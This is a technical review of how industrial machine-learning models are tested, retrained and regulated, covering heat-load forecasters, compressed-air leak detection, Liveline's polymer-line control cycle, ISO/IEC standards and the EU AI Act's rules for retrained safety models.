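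Few plants have enough data for a canary of this size. With the researchers' settings, a full cycle from drift to replacement takes about 6,390 cases, which is nearly nine months of hourly forecasts or more than five times the number of batches in Merck's records. Even if every label arrived immediately, the canary alone would need 2,100 cases, which is almost nine years of production at Merck and seven years of pumping cycles at Uddeholm. A plant with so little data has to rely mostly on backtests, and can use a short live trial to check the connections.

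### Forecasters that need no local training

Some plants could avoid retraining by using a pretrained forecaster, which is trained on a large collection of data and then keeps its parameters fixed. It takes the plant's recent history as input for each forecast, so it can follow changes in demand without being refitted. Regression testing is also simpler, because a team can save last winter's inputs and forecasts, rerun the inputs after any change to the surrounding software, and expect the same forecasts.

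In *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting*, Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) tested two such models on two district heating networks. Chronos-2 was trained on real and synthetic time series, and TabPFN-TS on synthetic tables containing no time series. Both forecast the next 24 hours of heat load from the previous 12 weeks of heat load and outdoor temperature. One network, in Munich, serves 11 buildings and is still growing. The other supplies most households in Flensburg.

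Over all of 2024, the typical error in Munich (root mean squared error relative to average load) was 12.48 per cent for Chronos-2, 13.07 per cent for TabPFN-TS and 14.61 per cent for the best model trained on the network's own 2023 data. In Flensburg, which changed less between the two years, the errors were closer together, at 9.82, 10.37 and 10.69 per cent respectively. The researchers had chosen the 12-week window using three weeks of Munich data from 2024, which may have slightly improved the results there but not in Flensburg.

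Models trained only once are easy to fault when the network is growing, so the researchers also retrained eight setups in Munich whenever a drift detector raised an alarm. These models were initially trained on data for 2020.

| Year | Drift alarms | Average error, never retrained | Average error, retrained | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 65 | 19.96% | 19.09% | 4.4% |
| 2022 | 26 | 19.55% | 17.62% | 9.9% |
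| 2023 | 27 | 22.85% | 19.67% | 13.9% |
| 2024 | 31 | 20.69% | 16.89% | 18.4% |

Retraining helped more each year as the original training data aged. It helped least in the year with the most alarms. The effect varied widely around the average. Retraining cut the error of one XGBoost model from 30.03 to 19.31 per cent over the four years, but made two of the eight setups worse. Chronos-2 still outperformed the retrained average by about 4 percentage points each year.

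These tests gave the models the actual future temperatures, which no heating company knows in advance. When the models used archived weather forecasts for the second half of 2024 instead, the error rose by 10.1 per cent for Chronos-2 and 7.4 per cent for TabPFN-TS. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the locally trained models. Chronos-2 also set the top of its predicted range too low, so actual loads exceeded it too often in both networks. Underestimating the load in this way is the expensive error for a heating company that needs enough capacity on the coldest mornings.

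A pretrained forecaster has no retraining step where a plant can catch bad data. A faulty meter reading enters the model's input immediately and stays there for 12 weeks, so the plant has to run its data checks before every forecast rather than before retraining.

The supplier now decides when the model changes, and an update can cause negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, even if nothing has changed at the plant. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies such flips when a company replaces the search component of a language system with one trained independently. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tests whether simple signals, such as low confidence or a large change in output between versions, can predict negative flips in language models, and finds none that works everywhere. Neither paper covers heat forecasts, but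 a heating company would be unwise to expect a simple warning sign.

Spoek and colleagues ran both forecasters on their own university's computers, with named versions of the software. A heating company can do the same, keep the version it has tested, and backtest each update on data from its own past winters before switching. If it instead sends its data to a model on the supplier's servers, it needs a contract that guarantees notice of updates and continued access to the old version, because otherwise it may learn of an update only when the forecasts change.

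## The model inside the plant's control system

A model that has passed every test on recorded data can still fail in live use. A backtest uses complete sensor records. In the plant, sensor values reach the model over a network, the model shares a small computer with other programs, and an operator may ignore its output. The network and computer are part of the plant's operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment.

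### A late signal that looks like a leak

Factories use compressed air to remove dust and cool equipment. Leaks waste energy and can let contaminants in, so Chatterjee and colleagues name this as an application where automated software testing would be useful. According to Power & Motion's *Machine Learning Models Predict Compressed Air Anomalies*, a leak model needs data on the total air flow and the on/off signals of the valves. The flow shows only how much air the factory is using, while the valve signals indicate how much it should be using. These signals come from the programmable logic controller (PLC), the small computer that switches the machines.

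Suppose a valve opens for 2 seconds and lets through 10 litres a second, but its signal reaches the model 3 seconds late. For those 2 seconds, the model receives data showing flow with every valve shut, which looks like a leak. The database stores the flow and valve readings under the time of measurement, so the delay disappears from the records and a held-out test will not include it. An engineer can reproduce the delay by replaying the readings in the order they arrived.

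A missing signal can hide a leak. Many programs fill a gap by repeating the last value. If that value was "open" and the valve has since closed, the model still predicts a flow of 10 litres a second through it. A leak of that size would then make the measured total match the predicted one.

A plant can keep a simpler method for when its main model is out of action. *Goals and Measures for Analyzing Power Consumption Data in Manufacturing Enterprises* describes a newspaper printer whose compressors' weekday electricity use fluctuated too much to reveal leaks. The 2020 study therefore used the average from Saturday noon to Sunday noon, when the presses were idle. This average rose steadily through 2017 and fell after the company repaired several leaks in early 2018. The method gives only one figure a week, but it needs no valve signals. Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues (2024), in *MLOps for Cyber-Physical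 Production Systems*, recommend this kind of backup, which is less accurate but needs fewer inputs.

### What an edge computer can and cannot do

Running the model on an edge computer shortens the network path, but the hardware may be too slow. In the experience of Faubel and colleagues, an on-premises server can return a prediction within a few hundred milliseconds, while a demanding task such as image analysis may take two to four times as long on a PLC. One of their cases is an electronics factory that packs and dispatches products as soon as the inspection model finds no defect. If a product arrives every 500 milliseconds and the model needs 800, each product adds 300 milliseconds to the delay, which reaches 30 seconds after 100 products. The line then has to stop or let products through unchecked, even though the model is still as accurate as before.

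*Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* (Boadu, Kyei and colleagues, 2026) compared local prediction with prediction in Amazon's cloud. Local prediction took 0.09 milliseconds, against 23.1 for a round trip to the cloud. However, the "edge" computer was a small rented server in an Amazon data centre, and it processed synthetic readings, so the data never crossed a factory network. Both times are also well under the paper's 100-millisecond limit for real-time safety responses.

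A better reason to run a model locally is that it can keep working when the connection fails. Boadu and colleagues planned to test this but postponed the experiment. A plant can run the test by unplugging a cable. The engineer should check that predictions continue, that alarms still reach the operator, and that messages stored during the outage arrive in the right order and without duplicates after reconnection.

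### Models that depend on other models

One model depends on another when it uses the other's output as an input or for training. McGlohon (2021) notes in *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk about Google's systems, that such pipelines may also share input data. A change that improves one model can then make the next one perform worse.

For example, a forecaster might predict a factory's compressed-air use from its production schedule, while a leak detector raises an alarm when the measured flow exceeds the forecast by more than 8 litres a second. If the forecast is 100 litres a second and a leak adds 10, the alarm goes off. But if the team then retrains the forecaster on a month that includes the leak, it predicts 110. The new version has a lower error and so performs better in a backtest, but the leak no longer triggers the alarm. The team would notice this problem if it reran the leak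 detector on past leaks after every change to the forecaster.

A feedback loop arises when a model's output changes the data it later learns from. For example, when an alarm stops a pump cycle, nobody observes how the cycle would have ended. In leak monitoring, suppose two halls have 50 leaks each, but the model mostly flags places in hall A. The maintenance team inspects the flagged places and records 40 leaks in hall A and 5 in hall B. A model trained on those records learns to predict eight times as many leaks in hall A as in hall B, so the next inspections also go mostly to hall A.

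The remedy is to collect some labels independently of the model, for example by periodically surveying the whole network for leaks. *Energy Saving Potential and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Compressed Air Leakages* (2026) reports 230 leak points found in one manufacturing plant over three measurement periods, so a survey can supply a useful number of examples.

### The Liveline system

Liveline Technologies, a Michigan company, has used learned models to control the production of polymer car parts since 2023. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Liveline employees, describes a system with more than 200 pairs of models on 10 production lines.

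Each pair serves one product on one line. The simulator reads 120 time steps of inputs, such as barrel temperatures and screw speed, and predicts the next 30 steps of outputs, such as melt temperature and part dimensions. The control policy recommends machine settings. It learns by trial and error in the simulator, where the reward at each step is

−Σ [αⱼ(yⱼ − τⱼ)² + βⱼvⱼ].

Here yⱼ is the simulated value of output j, τⱼ is its target, and vⱼ is 1 if the output is outside its specification and 0 otherwise. Engineers choose the weights αⱼ and βⱼ for each product.

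The system maintains the pairs in a seven-stage cycle:

1. It collects sensor data in packages and rejects unsuitable ones.
2. It trains several simulators with different neural-network designs.
3. It backtests them on production runs kept out of training and selects the best. If none passes, it chooses new data and tries once more.
4. It trains several policies in the selected simulator, using different learning algorithms.
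5. It backtests the policies and selects the best.
6. It installs the winner on the line's edge controller.
7. Once a week, it checks all pairs for drift, poor performance, equipment changes and new data, and restarts the cycle where necessary.

The order matters because a policy trained in an outdated simulator learns to control the process as it used to be. If only the policy has got worse, the system retrains it in the existing simulator.

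Each product goes through an average of 3.2 retraining cycles a quarter. Equipment or process changes trigger 68 per cent of them, and worse performance triggers the other 32 per cent. The data checks reject 8 to 12 per cent of packages, and 78 per cent of retrained models pass their backtest. The other 22 per cent never ran a production line, so nobody knows how many of them would have done well.

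### When good control makes data look bad

The data check contains another feedback loop. For each output, it calculates the share of the specification range that the middle half of the readings covers, and accepts a package only if this share lies between a minimum and a maximum. This is meant to provide examples both well inside the limits and near them. But a good controller keeps the readings close together, so the share shrinks as control improves.

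For normally distributed readings centred in the specification, the share is about 0.22 divided by the process capability index, Cpk, which measures how well a process stays within its limits. At the average Cpk values that Gu and colleagues report, this gives about 7.4 per cent under the conventional controller and 5.9 to 6.7 per cent under the learned policies. A system with a 7 per cent minimum would therefore accept data from the conventional controller and reject data from the learned policies. They warn that plants need to review these thresholds as specifications change, to avoid silently rejecting valid data. Plants should also review them after any clear improvement in control.

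### The fallback controller

A fallback controller is a conventional controller that takes over when the model is unavailable or out of bounds. Liveline uses a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, which calculates its correction from the current error e, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing:

correction = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt.

The PID controller runs continuously alongside the policy. It takes control if the policy fails or recommends a setting outside the permitted range, or if an operator overrides the policy. It also runs the line when no newly trained model passes its backtest. Liveline attributes no safety incidents to the learned models, and production continued each time the PID controller took over.

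The fallback does not react to a setting that is wrong but within range. It also does not help if a temperature sensor reads 10 °C too low, because the PID controller uses the same sensor and will overheat the polymer too.

Switching from the policy to the PID controller can also cause faults. If the policy holds a temperature 2 °C below the PID controller's target for an hour, the controller's accumulated error reaches 7,200 degree-seconds. Unless the software limits or resets that sum, the heater may jump to full power when the PID controller takes over. Conventional tests are good at finding such faults because an engineer can switch off the policy, send an impossible setting or press the override button, and know what should happen each time.

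### How much did the learned policy improve the process?

The main measure of success is Cpk. For an output with specification limits L and U, mean μ and standard deviation σ,

Cpk = min[(U − μ) / 3σ, (μ − L) / 3σ].

In an example from NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, the specification limits are 8 and 20, the mean is 16 and the standard deviation is 2. Cpk is the distance from the mean to the nearer limit, 4, divided by three standard deviations, 6, which gives a poor value of 0.67. A centred, normally distributed process with a Cpk of 1 produces 0.27 per cent rejects, and one with a Cpk of 2 produces about 2 in a billion.

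Liveline reports these averages for three sites:

| Control | Average Cpk | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63 | 7% |
| Tuned PID controller | 3.05 | 0% |
| Learned policy | 3.37 to 3.81 | 0% |

The headline improvement of 28 to 45 per cent is the learned policy's gain over no control. Its gain over the PID controller, which the plant would otherwise use, is 10 to 25 per cent. Even that gain would hardly reduce rejects, because a Cpk of 3.05 already implies almost none.

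The 7 per cent is hard to reconcile with a Cpk of 2.63, which puts the nearer limit 7.9 standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, no distribution can have more than 1/7.9², or 1.6 per cent, of its values that far from the mean. The average probably includes some outputs with a much lower Cpk, which a plant would want to see separately.

The uncontrolled figure also comes from the learned simulator, which calculated how the process would have behaved with the recorded settings. Gu and colleagues say the comparison covers identical production runs, but a physical run happens only once, so at most one of the three kinds of control could have been measured.

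This could bias the result in either direction. If Liveline compared a simulated baseline with real measurements of the policy, it may have understated the gain, because simulators often produce smoother output than real machines. If it simulated the policy as well, it may have overstated the gain, because a policy trained in a simulator tends to exploit the simulator's mistakes. On average, the simulators predict the direction of change correctly only 78 per cent of the time.

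A plant could avoid the problem by assigning production runs at random to the PID controller or the policy, then measuring and comparing the parts made under each.

### Policies that operators reject

A policy has no effect if operators override it. Faubel and colleagues observe that when a model gives wrong output, the best case is that users ignore it or switch it off, because following it could cause production losses or unsafe conditions. Operators may also switch off a model whose output is correct.

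Liveline allows for this in the score that selects a policy:

score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × Cpk − 0.5 × |departure|,

where the departure is the average difference between the settings the policy recommends and those recorded on the line. In a six-month trial at one site without the last term, operators overrode 23 per cent of the policies, although all of them had met every numerical threshold.

The trial covered only 15 policies, and 23 per cent does not match a whole number of overridden policies. Three would be 20 per cent and four would be 27 per cent. With so few policies, the true rate could be from about 4 to 55 per cent. Liveline gives no override rate for policies selected with the term, so the trial shows that operators reject some policies but not how much the term helps.

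The term penalises every departure from existing practice, including improvements. If reward, Cpk and departure all run from 0 to 1, a policy that copies existing practice, with a reward and a Cpk of 0.6 each, scores 0.30. A policy that achieves 0.9 on both but departs by 0.4 scores only 0.25. If operators have run a barrel too hot for years, the score favours policies that keep running it too hot.

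It can also miss large departures. As printed, the formula averages the differences before removing the sign, so a policy that is 10 °C above the usual setting half the time and 10 °C below it the other half counts as making no departure.

A plant could instead limit how far a policy may move a setting in one step, and ask operators to record why they override the policy. A reason such as "the die is worn" points to information the model lacks, while "we never run it this hot" may call for a supervised trial. Faubel and colleagues found that people usually trust a model more if they choose it themselves, often together with the data scientists. Letting people choose slows updates, because they are not always available.

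### Cell cultures with two laboratory results a day

The three plants that Faubel and colleagues describe in detail automate much less than Liveline does. The electronics, metal and chemical companies each run between 10 and 50 models, and in all three a person triggers retraining. All three avoid external servers because of concerns about sharing data.

Drug manufacturing has a different constraint, which is limited data. Khuat, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data*, studied tanks of living cells at the biotechnology company CSL. Every 45 to 55 minutes, an instrument shines light into the tank and records the scattered light, and a model uses this reading to estimate the glucose, lactate and ammonium levels. Laboratory measurements arrive only twice a day, and only 34 earlier runs were available to train on.

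The researchers tested the models on a run in which an accident had raised glucose to about four times its normal level, and on two runs with new nutrients and different cell lines. These are the glucose errors of a model trained on all 34 earlier runs, as a percentage of the range of measured values:

| Run | Never updated | Updated daily | Updated after each laboratory result |
|---|---|---|---|
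| Glucose accident, familiar nutrients | 7.02 | 2.08 | 1.98 |
| New nutrients, cell line A | 20.78 | 7.73 | 7.21 |
| New nutrients, cell line B | 17.33 | 8.73 | 6.48 |

When the nutrients changed, the old data hindered prediction. A method that builds a small new model for each prediction, using the 30 most similar records, reduced the error to 5.46 per cent for cell line A and 4.75 per cent for cell line B. All the methods improved greatly with updates, but three runs are too few to establish which is best.

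Frequent updating makes the laboratory part of the live system, so a result typed into the wrong row can distort the next estimate within the hour. Khuat and colleagues consider this risk small because trained operators verify the measurements. A company should still include a wrong laboratory value when it backtests the procedure that builds the models.

They also suggest that the estimates could help automate feeding, which would create a feedback loop. If the model overestimates glucose, the system will add too little, and a laboratory result could take about 12 hours to reveal the error. A fallback feeding schedule and a limit on each dose would reduce the damage.

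### Are most failures ordinary software faults?

Google's records support a software engineer who might object that most failures of such systems have little to do with machine learning, though not the further claim that conventional testing would catch them. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined a decade of outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Most had more to do with running a program across many computers than with machine learning. McGlohon gives the figures as 30 per cent "inherent to ML" and 40 per cent inherent to distributed systems. Each outage was labelled separately for machine learning and for distributed systems, so the two groups may overlap.

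*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a newer study from Microsoft, classified 156 serious incidents in services that run large language models. About 60 per cent were failures of the software that runs the models, such as timeouts and crashes, and about 20 per cent were infrastructure failures. These services are much larger than anything in a steelworks, but a plant's prediction service can also time out or run short of memory.

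Similar faults occur in manufacturing, as in Liveline's training pipeline. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Event-Driven ML Pipeline Orchestration for Manufacturing* that about 2 per cent of messages failed repeatedly in more than 40,000 jobs. Of these failures, 35 per cent involved memory, computing capacity or timeouts, and 65 per cent involved data quality, where ordinary faults are hard to distinguish from machine-learning faults. The team also found that a time limit was too short, so the system started some jobs again while they were still running, wasting about $2,000. On another occasion, four training jobs started at once on a cluster with room for two.

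The second half of the objection is weaker. A unit test would not have found the four simultaneous jobs, because the fault appeared only when several copies of a check that looked correct ran at once. McGlohon's list of typical causes includes overload and unexpected interactions between systems, which also require tests of the whole system under realistic load. Hegedűs and Varga write in *Tailoring MLOps Techniques for Industry 5.0 Needs* that most failures of industrial machine-learning projects occur at acceptance testing, when engineers integrate the model with the plant, though they do not give a count.

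Incident records also over-represent failures that people notice. Microsoft's categories include invalid output but not predictions that gradually become less accurate. Underwood (2021) warns in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are first discovered in public. Naveed and colleagues asked practitioners about all the problems they had met in live systems, not only outages, and the most common were poor outputs caused by drift, bad data and unfamiliar cases.

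An incident count does not measure how long each incident lasts. Suppose a prediction service crashes six times a year for two hours each time, and once a year drift makes its predictions useless for two months before anyone notices. Six of the seven incidents are ordinary software faults, but they account for only 12 of about 1,450 hours of failure. The crashes also trigger the fallback controller, whereas the plant keeps acting on the bad predictions.

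## What organisations test in practice and what standards require

A team that is satisfied with its model may still have to convince a customer, an insurer or an inspector. Judging whether a plant has adequate assurance therefore means asking separately what the team checks for its own purposes and what it must be able to show others. The two overlap less than one might expect, because practitioners mostly test accuracy, while standards and laws deal more with risk, documentation and human control. The strictest rules cover only models that protect people or property.

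### What practitioners test

Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, asked 22 practitioners in August and September 2025 which model properties they usually test. Accuracy made up about 19 per cent of the 128 answers, and latency (response time) and bias about 6 per cent each. Two answers mentioned drift, and one mentioned retrainability, the ability to produce a new version of a model from new data.

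The 19 per cent figure understates how dominant accuracy is, because the percentages are shares of the 128 answers, not of the 22 respondents. Accuracy had about 24 mentions, so nearly every respondent may have named it. Latency had about 8, so roughly two-thirds of respondents or more didn't name it.

Even these figures may overstate actual practice. Respondents were asked what people "do (or should)" test, so an engineer who has never measured latency could still list it. They took part by invitation and came from organisations that included a government technology centre, a research institute and a large industrial company. Such a small survey can't give reliable rates for industry.

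Lewis and colleagues attribute the narrow focus partly to how companies divide the work. The people who build a model often belong to a separate team or another company, and nobody tells them what the rest of the system needs. A developer working alone can't test whether the model will slow down other programs on the same edge computer. But the plant can set limits on memory and response time to prevent this, and the developer can test the model against them. The researchers therefore separated properties of the whole system from those that can be tested on the model and its data pipeline, and identified 30 of the latter.

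The respondents rated retrainability among the five easiest of the 30 properties to test, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain why so few people mentioned retraining. They may have been thinking of whether the training program runs on new data, which is easy to check. Showing that the retrained model is no worse than the old one takes far more evidence.

### Replacing a watchful eye

Data scientists often build the first version of a model in a notebook, a document that runs code one piece at a time and displays each result. In *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners between December 2024 and March 2025 about turning such prototypes into systems that run unattended. They identified 23 engineering changes, many of which replace manual inspection with an automated check. For example, instead of a data scientist looking over a table for gaps,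 a test counts the missing values and can stop the pipeline.

Someone who plots every pumping cycle will probably notice a stuck gauge without a rule for it. Once the code runs unattended, a programmer has to write that rule. Shome and colleagues call this postponed work "oversight debt" and consider it unavoidable for anyone who starts in a notebook. They warn that companies that budget only for tidying up the code will underestimate the cost.

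One interviewee described a changed database query that could have cost close to millions of euros. The developers had chosen not to tell the operations team about their decisions, to save time on coordination, and the resulting data errors did not stop the pipeline. The company introduced automatic alerts only afterwards.

Seven of the study's 13 interviewees worked in technology and the others in healthcare, banking, consultancy and one unspecified sector; none is identified as working in manufacturing or utilities. The need for automated data checks should also apply in those industries, because an unattended pipeline has nobody to notice bad data. One interviewee relied on A/B testing as a final check, but it compares two versions of a model on separate groups of users, which makes it hard to use in a plant with one furnace. Unlike a website, a factory has operators who watch the process,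 although they don't usually watch the data that will train the next model. The interviews record which changes people made, but the study didn't measure whether failures became rarer.

There is less evidence from factories. Faubel and Schmid (2024), in *MLOps*, interviewed staff at three large companies in Europe between August 2022 and February 2023: a carmaker, a maker of industrial control systems and an electronics manufacturer. The number of interviewees is five in the paper's text but six in its table. All three companies had a dedicated MLOps team and a well-defined process for deploying models, but their other practices differed considerably.

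The researchers looked for companies that already used MLOps on a large scale, and each company's contact person chose who would speak to them. The study therefore describes practice at well-equipped manufacturers about four years ago. At the electronics manufacturer, staff made a dataset by inserting wires correctly and incorrectly and photographing both. A software architect there was very pleased with the results, though a model tested only on staged faults may do worse on other faults.

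More recent work gives little reason to think that the typical factory has caught up, and Liveline's seven-stage cycle is probably an exception. Rajashekarappa and colleagues conclude from their review that fully automated MLOps frameworks for industry remain underdeveloped. In the thesis *Challenges and Solutions for Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Manufacturing Maintenance*, Rajashekarappa (2026) names four connected barriers to AI in plant maintenance: poor upkeep of deployed models, weak infrastructure, difficulty in scaling up and a lack of skills. Maintenance teams often know their machines well but may not know how to look after a model.

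### Standards without pass marks

ISO and IEC, the main international bodies for technical standards, jointly publish several documents on the quality of AI. One of them, ISO/IEC 25059:2023, is a quality model, a structured list of properties such as reliability and security. It adapts the general software list to AI. According to arc42's summary, the additions include robustness and intervenability, which is roughly whether an operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm. A plant and its supplier can use the list to agree on what they mean by "robust".

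The list doesn't specify how robust a system must be. *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) maps 33 papers published between January 2020 and January 2026. Individual papers among them object that the standard lacks metrics and thresholds, has no specific test methods for its key properties, and has gaps compared with the EU's AI Act. Lewis and colleagues add that it mixes properties of a model with properties of the whole system. These criticisms concern the 2023 edition. The draft of its replacement is ISO/IEC's *Software engineering*, which arc42 lists as having reached the final draft stage.

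The standard's lack of thresholds is easier to defend than its lack of test methods. An average error of 1.5 millibar suits Uddeholm's steel but is irrelevant to a heating company, so no international committee could set such a limit for everyone. Without specified test methods, however, a supplier could alter ten test cycles slightly, see no change in the predictions and call the model robust, and the plant would find little in the standard to contradict that claim.

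ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, listed as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), is a technical report on testing AI systems. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, listed as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) and published in November 2025, gives requirements and guidance for applying the general 29119 series on software testing to AI. A team first identifies the risks and then chooses tests that address them. This is sensible, but the tests cover only the risks the team has identified. When an alarm stops a cycle, the team can't see how that cycle would have ended. A team that hasn't realised this could follow the whole procedure and never measure false alarms.

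The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers vocabulary, quality measures and management for machine-learning data. Here too, the plant has to set the acceptable limits. For example, a completeness measure can show that 2 per cent of the pressure readings are missing, but the plant has to test the pump model to find out whether the gaps affect its performance.

### Models that perform safety functions

Functional safety concerns equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as a device that shuts off the gas when a burner's flame goes out. The basic standard for such electronic equipment is IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010. IEC has prepared a third edition that clarifies how the standard applies to AI. Voting on the new edition's second part was due to close on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's schedule.

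The draft sorts AI software into technology classes. Engineers can develop class I software with existing safety methods. Class II software needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate methods yet. A draft from BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard to class II only together with the extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. A tree ensemble that performed a safety function would probably belong in class II. But TS 22440 was still in preparation in 2026, and the comment period for a draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed in April.

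The main published guidance is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It offers advice rather than binding requirements, as the certification firm Nemko Digital points out. The report distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

The second arrangement avoids most of the difficulty. On a polymer line like Liveline's, a simple switch with its own temperature sensor could cut power to the heater whatever the model recommends. Engineers can test that switch with conventional methods. Liveline's own fallback controller wouldn't give the same protection, because it shares the model's sensor.

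### Which models the law reaches

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include safety components used to run critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The provider, the company that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and documentation, and make human oversight possible. The system must also have suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

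These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for critical infrastructure, but an amending law postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the law came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law itself, gives late technical standards as one reason for changing the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products.

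The amending law also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Under its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, a system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A system that only optimises performance, automates work or controls quality for reasons unrelated to safety does not. Most of the models described so far would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

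| Model | Likely position in the EU | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Uddeholm's pump model, which saves time on failed cycles | No safety function | No high-risk duties |
| A heat-demand forecast for choosing fuels | No safety function | No high-risk duties |
| A model meant to close a gas valve before the pressure becomes dangerous | High-risk under the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| A safety model in pressure equipment that needs third-party assessment | High-risk under the AI Act, as part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
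| A model that stops a press when a hand comes too close | Mainly the Machinery Regulation | January 2027 |

A forecaster's place in this table isn't guaranteed. The original Act also counted a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, and a recital can't override the law's articles. A utility also takes on a provider's duties if it makes an ordinary forecaster part of a safety system, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

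The amending law removes an overlap in the rules for machinery. The law firm Cooley explains that AI safety components in machines could previously have been subject to both the AI Act's high-risk rules and the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. Most of the AI Act's duties no longer apply directly to these components. Instead, the European Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

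The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories of equipment that must have a third-party assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The trade association CEMA notes that for machines with such behaviour, the manufacturer's risk assessment must consider how the machine will behave after it goes on the market. The machine's safety software must also store data each time it makes a decision.

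In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in several allied countries issued joint guidance on using AI in operational technology. It advises operators to understand the risks, consider whether a given use is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. The guidance is not law, but it covers models with or without a safety function, so it is also relevant to the pump model and the heat forecast.

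### Is a retrained model a new product?

Suppose a gas company has a model that closes a valve when it predicts a dangerous rise in pressure, and retrains the model every three months. If every version needed a new formal assessment, the company might stop retraining and keep using an outdated model. But without any reassessment, the original assessment would soon describe a model that the company no longer uses.

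Under the AI Act, whether a retrained high-risk system needs a new assessment depends on what the first one covered. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider had not planned for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. Quarterly retraining by engineers may not count as "continuing to learn", but the general definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes.

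The gas company should therefore have its retraining procedure assessed together with the first model. The documents would specify the data sources, the algorithm, the tests and the limits every version must meet. A version that stays within this plan shouldn't need a new formal assessment. Adding a new type of sensor could go beyond the plan, and using the model to control compressors as well would change its purpose.

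If the plan allows the model to miss at most 1 per cent of dangerous pressure rises, the company must test a version on about 300 such events without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is within the limit. A gas network should have fewer than that in three months, so the company would have to rely on old records and simulations. Reusing the same events for every version would gradually weaken the evidence. A backtest of the whole retraining procedure would help the assessor more than a single score for the first model.

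An overall limit can also hide negative flips, for instance if the new version catches more pressure rises caused by a faulty regulator but misses as many caused by ice that the old version caught. A good plan would set a separate limit for each known cause and have an engineer review every dangerous event that only the old version caught.

Under the Machinery Regulation's own definition, a "substantial modification" is a change that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, so that the machine needs further protective measures. If a factory retrains the model in a press guard on its own images, and the new version is worse at recognising hands in gloves, the change could meet this definition. The factory would then take on the manufacturer's duties. Retraining that made the guard safer wouldn't meet the definition, but nobody can know whether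 the guard is safer without testing the new version. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the new definitions will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk.

The scope of "self-evolving" is also unclear. A guard that adjusts its own parameters during production clearly qualifies. A model with fixed parameters, which changes only when the manufacturer sends an update, arguably does not evolve by itself. A manufacturer who relies on that reading to avoid a third-party assessment takes a legal risk until a court or the Commission settles the point.

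IEC 61508 requires engineers to analyse the effects of a change to a safety-related system before making it, and then to repeat the checks on the affected parts. In ordinary software, this analysis can spare them from retesting most of the program. After retraining a machine-learning model, however, engineers cannot assume that any part of its behaviour is unaffected, so they have to repeat all its tests.

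A conventional safety device avoids this, because retraining the model leaves the device unchanged. But the plant still has to check how often the new model makes the device act. Suppose a cut-off switch fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the old model lets the temperature reach the limit once a year, the switch will fail about once in 1,000 years. If the retrained model runs closer to the limit and reaches it every week, the switch will fail about once in 19 years.
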